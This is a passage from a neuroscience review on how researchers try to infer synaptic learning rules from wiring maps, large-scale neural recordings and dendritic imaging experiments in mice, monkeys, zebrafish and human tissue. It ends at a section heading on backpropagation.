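Other learning rules also predict the matching sizes that researchers often treat as a sign of Hebbian learning. Under backpropagation, both synapses have the same sending activity hⱼ and the same error share δᵢ, so they change identically. They also change identically under a reward-modulated rule if the reward signal reaches both. Matching sizes are therefore evidence that synapses change in response to shared signals, whatever those signals are. A poor match would point to chance or to influences local to each synapse.

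Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, studied tiny pieces of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, from three rats. In 17 cases, an axon formed two synapses on the same stretch of dendrite. The heads of the two spines typically differed in volume by less than a fifth, even though the largest spine head in the sample was 60 times the size of the smallest. When an axon contacted two different dendrites, the sizes matched no better than in random pairs.

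From this precision, the team estimated how many sizes a synapse could reliably distinguish. The median coefficient of variation within a pair (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083. They spaced the possible sizes so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring ones apart 69 per cent of the time, which gives

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

Here 60 is the range of sizes and 1.015 comes from the 69 per cent threshold. Twenty-six levels correspond to 4.7 bits of information per synapse. The measured precision would allow this many levels, but neurons may not use them all.

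The precision also constrains the learning rule, because synapses are unreliable. A spike often fails to release any neurotransmitter. If it succeeds with probability p, the number of spikes a synapse must average over to reach a coefficient of variation CV is

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

When p is 0.1 and CV is 0.083, this comes to about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. When p is 0.5, it is about 145 spikes, or two and a half minutes. Other sources of noise would lengthen these times. A rule that made a large, lasting change after every pair of spikes could not produce such a close match unless something else smoothed the results. Bartol and colleagues point to an enzyme in the spine that adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

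But the synapses in each pair were within a few micrometres of each other, so local conditions could have helped to equalise them. The team also left out a cluster of three synapses that shared one swelling of an axon. The middle synapse was larger than its neighbours despite their shared history, possibly because it had access to more neurotransmitter.

### Two sizes of synapse in the cortex

In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) looked at pairs of synapses that were much farther apart. They used an earlier, smaller MICrONS map of another mouse's visual cortex. It contained 1,735 connections between pyramidal cells (the main type of excitatory neuron) in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex. Of these, 160 consisted of exactly two synapses, which were typically 46.5 micrometres apart and often on different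 branches.

The spine sizes fitted a mixture of two overlapping groups better than a single continuous distribution. A typical large spine had about four and a half times the volume of a typical small one. The two synapses in a pair usually belonged to the same group. Both were small in 49 per cent of pairs, both were large in 33 per cent, and the remaining 18 per cent were mixed. If the synapses had been independent, about 49 per cent of pairs would have been mixed. Within each group, though, the exact sizes of paired synapses showed no significant correlation.

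Two checks support the idea that shared activity determined which size group a pair of synapses fell into. Pairs that were far apart matched at least as well as close ones, so signals passing between neighbouring synapses cannot explain the result. Synapses that shared only an axon or only a receiving neuron did not match, which rules out the simple explanation that some neurons make large synapses everywhere. Molecular differences between particular pairs of cells could still determine the size without any learning.

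Dorkenwald and colleagues consider two ways activity might produce the groups. Learning could flip a molecular switch with two stable states in each synapse, or a learning rule could push graded synapses towards an upper or lower limit, where they pile up. They tentatively prefer the switch, because they find it hard to see how pushing synapses towards limits would give such a strong match between groups and so little match within them. In either case, the remaining variation in size may come from spontaneous fluctuations, which experiments have found to continue even when drugs block neural activity.

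The evidence for two peaks in synapse sizes is fairly weak. A test comparing one peak with two gave a p-value of 0.04. The peaks also disappeared when the team included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the map. The team suspects these axons came from a mixture of cell types, each with its own range of synapse sizes.

The two studies have different implications for models of learning. In the rat hippocampus, shared activity seems to set a synapse's size finely enough to store 4.7 bits of information. In these cortical connections, it seems to determine mainly whether the synapse is large or small, which is at most one bit. The standard equations for Hebbian, reward-modulated and error-driven learning all change weights gradually, so if the cortical result holds up, they would need a switch or firm limits. The difference could be due to the brain region, the cell types or the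 distance between the synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that even within the hippocampus, one region shows no correlation between paired synapses.

### Wiring patterns as traces of spike timing

Researchers have also looked for traces of learning rules in how small groups of neurons connect. If neuron A regularly fires just before neuron B, standard spike-timing-dependent plasticity favours the synapse from A to B over any from B to A, so one might expect mostly one-way connections. A rule that strengthened synapses whichever neuron fired first would favour two-way connections.

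In *A family of synaptic plasticity rules shapes triplet motifs in recurrent networks*, Cusseddu, Festa and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning to three neurons, which can be joined in 13 patterns. They derived equations that predict which patterns will emerge from a given spike-timing rule, and checked them in simulations of large networks. No single rule in the family they studied could generate every pattern, but combinations of rules could. Maps and recordings from several animals show a variety of these patterns, so the team suggests that brains use several rules at once.

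This approach links a learning rule to the wiring it should leave behind, as a Bayesian test requires. Inferring the rule from the wiring is harder. In *Emergence of Connectivity Motifs in Networks of Model Neurons* (2013), a spike-timing rule produced mostly two-way connections in one network, but mostly one-way connections when the synapses weakened briefly with repeated use. *Self-organization of microcircuits in networks of neurons with plastic synapses* (2014) found that whether a pattern grew stronger or weaker could depend on its initial strength, and that predictions based on two neurons at a time were often wrong for the whole network. A count of three-neuron patterns in MICrONS would therefore be useful mainly alongside measurements of those synapses' short-term behaviour and an estimate of the wiring before learning.

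### A sample of human cortex

The human map is similar in size to the mouse map but thinner. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The piece covers all six layers of the cortex but is only 0.17 millimetres thick, so many of its cells' branches are cut off. It contains about 57,000 cells, about 16,000 of them neurons, and about 150 million synapses. Comparable mouse cortex has nearly ten times as many neurons per cubic millimetre. The initial release included 104 proofread cells.

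Its most interesting feature for the study of learning is a small number of very strong connections. When an axon contacted a neuron, it formed one synapse in 96.5 per cent of cases and four or more in under 0.1 per cent. Yet among 2,743 neurons with many mapped inputs, 39 per cent had at least one input with seven or more synapses. One excitatory axon formed 53 synapses with a single inhibitory neuron, in clusters at eight places where the two cells crossed. Because the software often breaks axons into pieces, the true number of strong connections is probably higher.

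Either repeated learning or development could have built these connections. There are no recordings of the neurons' activity, so researchers cannot check whether strongly connected cells responded alike. But they could use the connections to extend the test of whether synapses with a shared history match in size. The 53 synapses between those two neurons form 1,378 such pairs, far more than any connection in the smaller mouse map provides. The woman's epilepsy or her medication might have subtly altered the tissue, although it looked normal under a light microscope.

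### What one snapshot leaves out

The MICrONS mouse watched videos but did not learn a task for a reward, and researchers preserved its brain about a week after the last recording. The data therefore show how its neurons responded at one stage of its life and how they were wired shortly afterwards. Only excitatory neurons carried the calcium sensor, so researchers mapped the inhibitory neurons but did not record their activity.

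A teaching signal could also come from outside the mapped volume. Axons that carry reward signals into the cortex start deep in the brain, so a map of one cubic millimetre would contain only fragments of them. In the smaller map that Dorkenwald and colleagues used, almost all the synapses on pyramidal cells came from axons whose cell bodies were outside it. A learning rule that fits the visual cortex also might not apply to areas that control movement or store memories.

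Ding and colleagues' wiring results all come from one mouse, so mapping more mice would show which findings are general. But researchers could not compare the maps neuron by neuron, as they do with flies. Bae and colleagues explain that a fly cell type often has just a few members, which behave alike in every fly, whereas a mouse cell type includes a huge number of cells with different preferences. A comparison of trained and untrained mice would therefore have to use statistics, such as the share of large synapses. It could show what training changed on average, but not the order in which the changes happened or the activity that caused each one.

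## Recording large numbers of neurons while animals behave and learn

Unlike a wiring map, recordings can follow an animal's neurons while it learns. In the tests on artificial networks, researchers could best identify the learning rule from such recordings, but mostly when they also knew the neurons' inputs, which is rarely possible in a living brain.

### How much of a brain researchers can record

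Electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in 2008, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Over the same period, voltage imaging grew from hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands, and calcium imaging from a few thousand to about a million in mouse cortex. The Allen Institute estimates that the whole mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so even the largest of these recordings covers less than 2 per cent of them.

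The zebrafish larva is small and transparent, and it is the only vertebrate in which researchers can film activity throughout the brain cell by cell. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one larva. Each scan of the brain took 0.914 seconds, during which a neuron can fire many times.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They add that large recordings from freely moving animals are still rare. Electrodes capture the timing of spikes better than other methods, and their coverage is improving. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used two new probes together to record from 3,072 sites in mice, covering more than 20 brain regions across the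 study.

### Where task signals appear in the mouse brain

Because electrodes have limited reach, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, combined recordings from many animals. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and inserted probes 699 times on a grid covering half the brain. The probes reached 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units, many of which mix the spikes of several neurons. Of all the units, 75,708 passed strict tests for being a single neuron.

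In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. The pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. In some trials the pattern was invisible, but the mice still chose correctly 58.7 per cent of the time because they had learned which side was currently more likely.

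The team then looked for neurons whose firing depended on one feature of the task when the others stayed the same. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished a left pattern from a right one in the first tenth of a second. About 4 per cent signalled the coming choice just before the wheel moved, with the largest shares in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus. Feedback signals were far more widespread, and a simple statistical model could use the activity in nearly any recorded region to determine whether the mouse had just received a reward. Wheel speed could be decoded from activity in 163 of 201 regions.

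A reward-modulated learning rule needs a signal that reaches many synapses at about the same time, and the feedback responses may be that signal. After the earliest responses, they reached most regions at roughly the same time, which the team takes as a sign of a common broadcast. But mice also lick when they receive water, and during rewards, activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second, closely tied to the licking. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that movement probably accounts for more of the response than reward itself. They suggest separating the two by stimulating the dopamine system directly, without giving the animal water.

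The map also shows little about change during learning, because the mice had finished training before the recordings began. A typical session used two probes, which together isolated about 200 neurons. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, partly address this sparse coverage. They trained a network on recordings from 20 of these mice to estimate activity in areas that a session had missed, using data from other mice in which probes had reached those areas. Their method assumes that the relationship between areas is consistent across animals and sessions. This assumption is reasonable for mice that have all mastered the same task, but less so during learning, which may change that relationship.

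### Learning without reward

In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded neural activity in mice before and after learning. The mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors with natural textures on the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. One group could earn water in the leaf corridor, and after about two weeks these mice licked in anticipation there but not in the other corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never received water. A third group saw only striped walls, to control for the effects of running in virtual reality.

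Calcium imaging captured between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons per session, in the primary visual cortex and the areas around it. For each neuron, the team measured how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂)/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. They counted a neuron as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. A neuron with averages of 1.3 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both corridors would just qualify.

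After training, many more neurons in a group of areas towards the middle of the brain were selective. The mice that had never received a reward showed a similar increase, but those that had seen stripes showed none.

The team found the same result in a harder test, which added a second, never-rewarded leaf corridor made from a different part of the same photograph. The water-trained mice licked there at first but eventually stopped. In the same middle areas, more neurons came to distinguish the two leaf corridors in both groups of mice, even though the unrewarded group received no water in either corridor.

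The basic reward-modulated rule can't explain this. When a mouse expects no reward and gets none, r − r̄ is zero, so the weights don't change. The changes in these areas therefore seem to come from unsupervised learning, which needs no rewards or correct answers.

Several rules remain possible. Oja's rule is unsupervised, and so is backpropagation when the network's objective is to predict or reconstruct its own input. A three-factor rule could also work if its third factor were surprise instead of reward, since the textures were new to both groups at first. Zhong and colleagues found that many neurons in the primary visual cortex and the areas to its side responded to the second leaf corridor while it was new, and that fewer did after a week. So the brain had a novelty signal available, though nobody has shown that it controls plasticity here.

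The main comparison was also small, with four rewarded mice and nine unrewarded ones. It could easily have missed a modest effect of reward, so "mostly unsupervised" is a safer conclusion than "entirely unsupervised".

Reward did affect activity in areas towards the front of the visual cortex. Some neurons there became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water came. This pattern appeared only in the water-trained mice. The neurons' activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound that announced the water, just as licking increased, so they were not simply controlling licking. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this prediction of reward may serve as a teaching signal for learning the task.

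If exposure alone builds useful responses, it should speed up later training. The team tested this with 23 new mice. Eleven spent ten days running past textures without reward, seven ran past stripes, and five had no such experience. When rewards began, the first group learned to tell the corridors apart much faster. One of these mice stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten trials. The other two groups did not distinguish the corridors on the first day they had to lick for water, although all three groups did well by the fifth day of training. Running past stripes gave no similar benefit, so the faster learning came from exposure to the textures rather than from practice at running.

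Engineers train many AI systems in the same order, first on unlabelled data and then on a task. Models of the visual system give some independent support for the idea that mouse visual cortex also learns without labels. According to *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, networks trained to form general descriptions of images without labels matched mouse visual cortex much better than networks trained to name objects. In primates, the two kinds had matched about equally well. This is evidence about what the cortex learns to do, but it doesn't show how each synapse changes.

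### Working backwards from firing rates to a rule

*Inferring learning rules from distributions of firing rates in cortical neurons* (2015), by Sukbin Lim and colleagues, makes a more specific proposal based on a much smaller set of recordings. The recordings came from a few dozen neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps recognise objects. The monkeys had seen some images thousands of times and others never. On average the neurons responded less to the familiar images, but each neuron's strongest responses to familiar images were stronger than its strongest responses to new ones.

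Senn and Sacramento (2015), in *Backward reasoning the formation rules*, lay out the inference, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect a neuron's firing rates for the novel images and, separately, for the familiar ones.
2. Pair the rates by rank, so that the strongest response to a novel image goes with the strongest response to a familiar one, and so on down. The difference within each pair stands for the effect of learning.
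3. Convert each rate into the input that would have produced it, using the neuron's response function φ. The change in input is Δh = φ⁻¹(r_familiar) − φ⁻¹(r_novel).
4. Subtract the part of Δh that arises because the neuron's partners also changed their firing, and scale the rest to allow for how active those partners were. What remains is the change in synaptic weight for each level of postsynaptic activity.

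To illustrate the first three steps with invented numbers, suppose the neuron's firing rate is the square of its input, so φ⁻¹ is a square root.

| Rank of image | Rate if novel | Rate if familiar | Change in rate | Change in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 40 | 44 | +4 | +0.31 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | −2 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | −3 | −0.52 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −2 | −0.50 |
| 5 (weakest) | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.41 |

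The input rises for the image that drove the neuron hardest and falls for the rest. The switch from weakening to strengthening lies somewhere between 20 and 40 spikes per second, before the correction in step 4 moves it slightly higher. In the monkeys, Lim and colleagues found the same pattern, which corresponds roughly to

Δw ∝ (y − θ) · x

where θ is a threshold. Synapses weaken when the neuron fires below its threshold and strengthen when it fires above. Neurons that fired more on average had higher thresholds. Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro had proposed a rule of this kind in 1982 on theoretical grounds, and researchers call it the BCM rule.

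The team put the rule into a simulated network, which reproduced the changes in firing rates only after they also kept the total excitatory strength onto each neuron constant. Without this constraint, the rule weakened the synapses too much because most responses fall below the threshold.

The inference depends on several assumptions. Responses must be paired by rank because the novel and familiar images were different, so no recording followed the response to one image from first viewing to last. To estimate φ, the team had to assume that the inputs produced by novel images follow a bell curve, though other curves gave the same qualitative result. Step 3 also assumes that learning does not change φ. The method treats the rule as a presynaptic part multiplied by a postsynaptic part, and recordings from single cells reveal only the postsynaptic part. Finally, it attributes the whole change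 to synapses between excitatory neurons in this area.

Even if all of this holds, the formula fits both Hebbian and error-driven learning rules. In the BCM rule, which is Hebbian, θ is a slowly moving average of the neuron's own activity. Senn and Sacramento point out that θ could instead follow the activity within about 10 milliseconds, as the dendrites' prediction of the neuron's output. Then y − θ would be a prediction error, and the rule would be error-driven. The recordings compared only new images with very familiar ones, so they could not show how θ changes. Responses at intermediate stages of familiarity would help.

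### When the change happened somewhere else

When Lim returned to these recordings, the timing of the responses cast doubt on the last assumption, about which synapses changed. In *Mechanisms underlying sharpening of visual response dynamics with familiarity*, Lim (2019) notes that responses to familiar images drop quickly and then rebound about 230 milliseconds after the image appears, while responses to novel images fade slowly. A network with the 2015 rule alone produced no rebound.

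Adding adaptation, a neuron's tendency to fire less after it has been active, made a rebound possible. Strengthened connections among the most active neurons raise their activity, adaptation lowers it, and the resulting brief oscillation spreads to the other neurons. But the 2015 rule weakens most of the connections that carry the oscillation to the other neurons. In Lim's simplified equations, the other neurons' activity would then dip whenever that of the most active neurons rose, whereas in the monkeys the activity of both groups rose and fell together.

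Lim concluded that connections within the area had strengthened overall and that the lower average response came from weaker inputs from outside it. In a more realistic version of the model, strengthening and weakening within the area were more evenly balanced. Lim also could not rule out changes at inhibitory synapses. Researchers therefore first took the same drop in activity as evidence that one set of synapses had weakened, and later as evidence that a different set had.

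Any attempt to infer synaptic plasticity from neural activity faces the problem that different changes can have the same effect on activity. Suppose a neuron's output is y = g · w · x, where g is its excitability, w is the strength of its synapse and x is its input. At first, g is 1, w is 0.5 and x is 2, so y is 1. As the animal learns, y rises to 1.2. The synapse could have strengthened to 0.6. It could also have stayed the same while its input grew to 2.4 because of learning in an earlier area, or g could have risen to 1.2, perhaps because the animal was paying more attention. Recording x as well as y would reveal a change in input, but it can't distinguish a stronger synapse from higher excitability.

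The mice in the brain-wide map adjusted to each switch of the favoured side within about five to ten trials. Their behaviour also can't show whether they did so by changing synapses or by holding recent outcomes in ongoing activity.

Mehta and colleagues, who recovered Oja's rule from simulated activity, say the brain's learning rules remain an open problem because there are no large-scale recordings of synaptic change. *Manifold transform by recurrent cortical circuit enhances robust encoding of familiar stimuli* supports this view with a simulated network that learned 25 photographs. The network's average response to the photographs fell whether it used a general Hebbian rule or the BCM rule, and a similar share of neurons became less active in each case. A weaker response to familiar images is therefore not evidence for one of these rules over the other.

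The recording method can also distort the change researchers measure. Calcium imaging of mouse primary visual cortex has consistently shown weaker responses to familiar patterns. With electrodes, *Electrophysiological Signatures of Visual Recognition Memory across All Layers of Mouse V1* found that each flip of a familiar pattern set off a higher peak of firing, followed by a long quiet period that lowered the average. The peak lasted only tens of milliseconds, so the calcium sensors probably missed it. Someone fitting a learning rule to the calcium data would see the decrease in activity but not the brief increase that electrodes detect.

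### Predicting activity without knowing the rule

Some groups train artificial networks to predict neural activity as accurately as possible, without trying to explain the mechanism behind it. A foundation model of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025, learned from recordings of several mice and can adapt to a new mouse with little extra data. Ding and colleagues used a digital twin based on this model to estimate how similarly pairs of MICrONS neurons respond. Such models usually cover a tiny part of the brain. Lueckmann and colleagues note that the data for Sensorium, an earlier prediction contest, came from less than 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the mouse brain.

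ZAPBench tests how well models predict neural activity across nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. During the recording, the fish's head was fixed, its tail was free, and it saw nine kinds of visual scene. A model receives either 4 or 256 frames of activity and must predict the next 32, which span about half a minute. Its score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded brightness, measured relative to each neuron's baseline, so lower is better. One of the nine kinds of scene appears only in the final test.

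Lueckmann and colleagues found that most models beat simple guesses, such as a neuron's recent average. The best model overall worked directly on the three-dimensional film. Models that first reduced each neuron to a single series of numbers seemed to make little use of other neurons' activity, so a good forecast may not reflect the brain's connections.

According to *Aster* (2026), the best model designed by people has an error of 0.0182 when it predicts the next frame from the previous four. Training it took 36 hours on 16 high-end processors. Aster, an AI system that writes and improves programs by itself, produced a model with the same error that needed 1/190 as much computing. Progress on the benchmark may therefore be quick, but a better score would not necessarily bring anyone closer to finding a learning rule.

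A model can forecast neural activity accurately without identifying the learning rule. Suppose a single synapse follows y = w · x, where w increases slowly as the animal learns. A forecaster who sees the latest x and y can divide y by x to get the current w, then multiply it by the next x to predict the next y. Because w barely changes between frames, the forecast will be almost perfect whether w grows through a Hebbian, reward-modulated or error-driven rule. The differences between the rules build up over many minutes, so they barely affect a score based on the next half-minute.

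The zebrafish recording includes some learning. In the first ten minutes, the experimenters changed how far each tail flick appeared to carry the fish, and the fish adjusted the strength of its swimming. Researchers could use this part to compare candidate rules by testing which one predicts the activity late in the adjustment from the activity at its start.

Researchers will soon also have a wiring map of the same fish. Software has finished the first stages of the mapping, and specialists are proofreading the result. The fish will be the first vertebrate with both a whole-brain activity recording and a whole-brain wiring map.

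Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, and they call for experiments that disturb chosen neurons. In another fish, an experimenter could stimulate a neuron with light before and after the adjustment and compare the responses of its partners. A stronger response in just one partner would point to a change in the connection between the two cells, while a stronger response in all of them would suggest a change in the stimulated neuron or in the state of the whole brain.

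## Experiments that follow single synapses and dendrites during learning

Researchers can already stimulate chosen neurons in a mouse before and after it learns, and compare how other neurons respond. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for changed connections. Each of the ten mice could bring a water spout within reach by activating a single neuron in its motor cortex, and the team chose a new neuron for each session. Within 40 trials, that neuron's average response had roughly doubled, while most of the several hundred other neurons in view changed little.

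After each session, the team used light to activate 100 groups of ten neurons, about 20 times each, and recorded how strongly other neurons responded. They compared results from consecutive days in six mice. If a neuron's activity had become more correlated with a group's activity during learning, stimulating that group tended to excite the neuron more than it had the day before. In simulations, this pattern appeared when synapses within the motor cortex changed, but not when only the synapses bringing signals into it changed. The experiment is therefore evidence that some of the learning took place inside the motor cortex.

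The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.06, which accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in noisy measurements. Stimulation can also spread through several synapses in a row, so a stronger response does not show which synapse changed.

The changes were concentrated in neurons that were active before each trial began, and Daie and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Learning might target these neurons because their synapses strongly influence what happens next. Or the neurons might change more easily, for example because they receive more of some neuromodulator. Only the first explanation requires a precise solution to the credit assignment problem. Researchers need measurements from the synapses and dendrites themselves to decide between such explanations.

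### Two learning rules in one neuron

William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses in a 2025 study in *Science*, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*. Over two weeks, mice learned to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. The team watched pyramidal cells in layer 2/3 of the motor cortex with two glowing sensors. One detected glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter, as it arrived at a synapse, and the other measured calcium in the receiving neuron. Together the sensors gave x and y for synapses whose strength the team was also tracking.

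A pyramidal cell has two sets of dendrites. Basal dendrites spread out around the cell body, and apical dendrites extend towards the surface of the brain. Synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb proposed. Synapses on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours, whether or not the neuron fired. In simplified form, the two rules for a synapse i are

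Basal: Δwᵢ ∝ xᵢ · y

Apical: Δwᵢ ∝ xᵢ · (sum of xⱼ over nearby synapses j)

Suppose a synapse and two of its neighbours each have an activity of 1, but the neuron stays silent. The basal rule gives no change because y is zero, while the apical rule gives a change proportional to 2.

The team tested this difference by preventing some neurons from firing. Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) reproduces the study's abstract, which reports that the block reduced strengthening at basal synapses but did not affect apical plasticity. This is strong evidence that the basal rule depends on the neuron's own spikes. The evidence for the apical rule is weaker, because blocking spikes showed only that apical plasticity does not require them. The link with neighbouring synapses is a correlation, and another factor affecting a whole stretch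 of dendrite could make the synapses there both active and more likely to strengthen.

Most of the strengthening happened early in training, and tended to be in neurons that later became more involved in the movement. That timing is consistent with the changes helping the mice to learn, but does not prove that they did. Piette, Gervasi and Venance (2023), in *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, point out that only a few experiments have controlled a learned behaviour by both strengthening and weakening synapses. In one, researchers weakened the synapses that carry sound signals to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. The animals stopped showing fear of a sound they had learned to fear, and showed it again when the researchers strengthened the synapses.

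It is also unclear how widely the two rules apply, because the study covered one type of neuron in one region. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found a different division in the auditory cortex. After mice learned to fear a sound, the sound evoked larger calcium responses in the outermost apical dendrites of layer 2/3 cells but not in the basal ones. They measured whole dendrites rather than single synapses, so the two results do not contradict each other. Both results suggest that models should not treat a pyramidal cell as a single point where all inputs follow the same rule.

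Many methods for inferring learning rules treat it that way. For example, Mehta and colleagues fitted one formula to every plastic synapse in a network. Such a method could return an average that describes neither type of synapse if it were applied to a mixture of apical and basal synapses. Their formula also has no term for the activity of neighbouring synapses, so it could not express the apical rule however much data they had.

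In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says the discovery fundamentally changes how researchers understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. That claim seems too strong, because neither rule involves a reward or an error, so neither explains how a synapse comes to change in the direction that improves lever pressing. In *Your brain doesn't learn the way we thought* (2025), Wright and Komiyama write that they do not know exactly why or how the rules differ. The psychobiologist Ignacio Morgado, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, thought the work would mainly interest specialists in the physiology of neurons.

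### A single event that changes many synapses

Some neurons in the hippocampus follow a rule that departs further from Hebb's. Many cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. A cell can acquire a place field after a single plateau potential, a surge of voltage and calcium in its outer dendrites that lasts much longer than a spike. Synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after the plateau then change in strength.

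Researchers call this behavioural-timescale plasticity because it works over seconds, the timescale on which animals act. Spike-timing rules work over tens of milliseconds and usually need many repetitions. According to *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, behavioural-timescale plasticity also differs in that it depends on when an input arrives relative to the plateau, not on when the receiving cell fires. The plateau depends on signals from another region, the entorhinal cortex.

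Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, model this with eligibility traces. Each input leaves two traces at its synapse, one for strengthening and one for weakening, and both last for seconds. A plateau converts them into a lasting change. A simple formula that captures the main features is

Δw = P · [a · (w_max − w) − b · w]

P is 1 if a plateau occurs and 0 if it does not. The sizes of the two traces at that moment are a and b, and w_max is the greatest strength the synapse can reach. If w_max is 1, a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, a plateau increases the weight of a weak synapse from 0.2 by 0.42 and reduces the weight of a strong one from 0.9 by 0.21.

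*A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* shows what such plasticity can do in a simulated neuron, on a track that takes ten seconds to run:

1. On the second lap, a plateau lasting 0.3 seconds occurs 3.5 seconds after the start. On the third lap, the neuron responds between about 1.5 and 5 seconds, so it has acquired a place field.
2. On the fourth lap, a plateau occurs at 2 seconds. By the fifth lap, a field from 0 to 3.5 seconds has replaced the old one.
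3. On the sixth lap, a plateau occurs at 7.5 seconds, far from the existing field. On the seventh lap, the neuron has two fields.

*Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that plateaus near an existing place field caused less strengthening and more weakening than plateaus elsewhere. One possible reason was that synapses weaken when the neuron is already strongly excited, and another was that they weaken when they are already strong. In an undisturbed animal these conditions occur together, because strong synapses excite the neuron inside its field. The researchers separated them by changing the neuron's voltage directly. Together with modelling, the results showed that the effect depended on the synapse's current strength, w.

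Passive recordings leave this sort of ambiguity unresolved. The resulting rule also does not include y, so a search limited to combinations of presynaptic and postsynaptic firing would miss it. The plateau takes the place of the teaching signal s and is specific to one neuron. Piette and colleagues list conditions that favour a plateau, including strong inputs, reduced inhibition of the dendrites and suitable neuromodulators. These conditions arise, for instance, when an animal explores somewhere new. But they do not establish whether the brain selects the neurons whose changes would most improve behaviour.

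### Dendritic signals that depend on a neuron's role

To test whether a teaching signal is suited to a particular neuron, researchers must know whether that neuron should become more or less active, and nobody knows this for natural behaviour. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025; published in Nature in February 2026) solved this problem with a brain–machine interface, which let them choose each neuron's role in the task. "Vectorized" means that the signal has a separate value for each neuron.

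In each of six mice, the team chose eight or ten layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. They randomly divided these neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−. P+ activity rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and P− activity rotated it away. A mouse earned sugar water if it reached the target within 28 seconds. The team set the target so that about half the trials would succeed by chance on the first day. Over two weeks the mice succeeded more often and faster, mainly because their P− neurons became less active.

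Theorists have suggested that layer 5 cells could keep their teaching signals apart from their ordinary inputs by receiving them in different places. Ordinary sensory inputs would arrive near the cell body, and feedback would arrive at the tuft, the spray of branches at the top of the apical dendrite. The team therefore filmed calcium at two heights on each cell's apical trunk, one near the cell body and one just below the tuft. The two nearly always lit up together, but the relative brightness varied. For each event the team calculated

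residual = D − (m · S + c)

where S is the size of the event near the cell body, D is its size near the tuft, and m and c describe the straight line that best fits all of that cell's events. If the line predicts 2.0 near the tuft and the microscope records 2.6, the residual is +0.6 and the dendrite has amplified the event. A negative residual means that the dendrite has weakened it.

The dendrites of P+ neurons amplified events more when the pattern was moving towards the target than when it was moving away. The dendrites of P− neurons did the opposite. A broadcast signal would have pushed both groups in the same direction. The difference appeared in all six mice. Neurons were assigned to the two groups at random, so an existing difference between cell types is unlikely to explain it.

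The neurons' own activity might have affected the dendritic measurement, since P+ neurons were bound to be more active when the error was falling. The team repeated the analysis with only those neurons whose activity near the cell body was the same whether the error was rising or falling, and found the same pattern.

In a second set of mice, the team used light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress the tufts. These neurons are in layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex. Activating them abolished the opposing signals and disrupted learning. It also made the pyramidal cells less active, which could have put the target out of reach, but the team recalibrated the target while the light was on. Still, suppressing the tufts may disturb attention or the processing of the pattern as well as any teaching signal. The experiment shows that mice need working tufts to learn this task, but it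 is weaker evidence that they need these particular signals.

These results are the best evidence so far that cortical neurons receive signals suited to their own effect on behaviour. Mark Harnett, who led the study, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that the results are the first biological evidence of this kind of learning in the cortex.

### Why the result does not establish backpropagation

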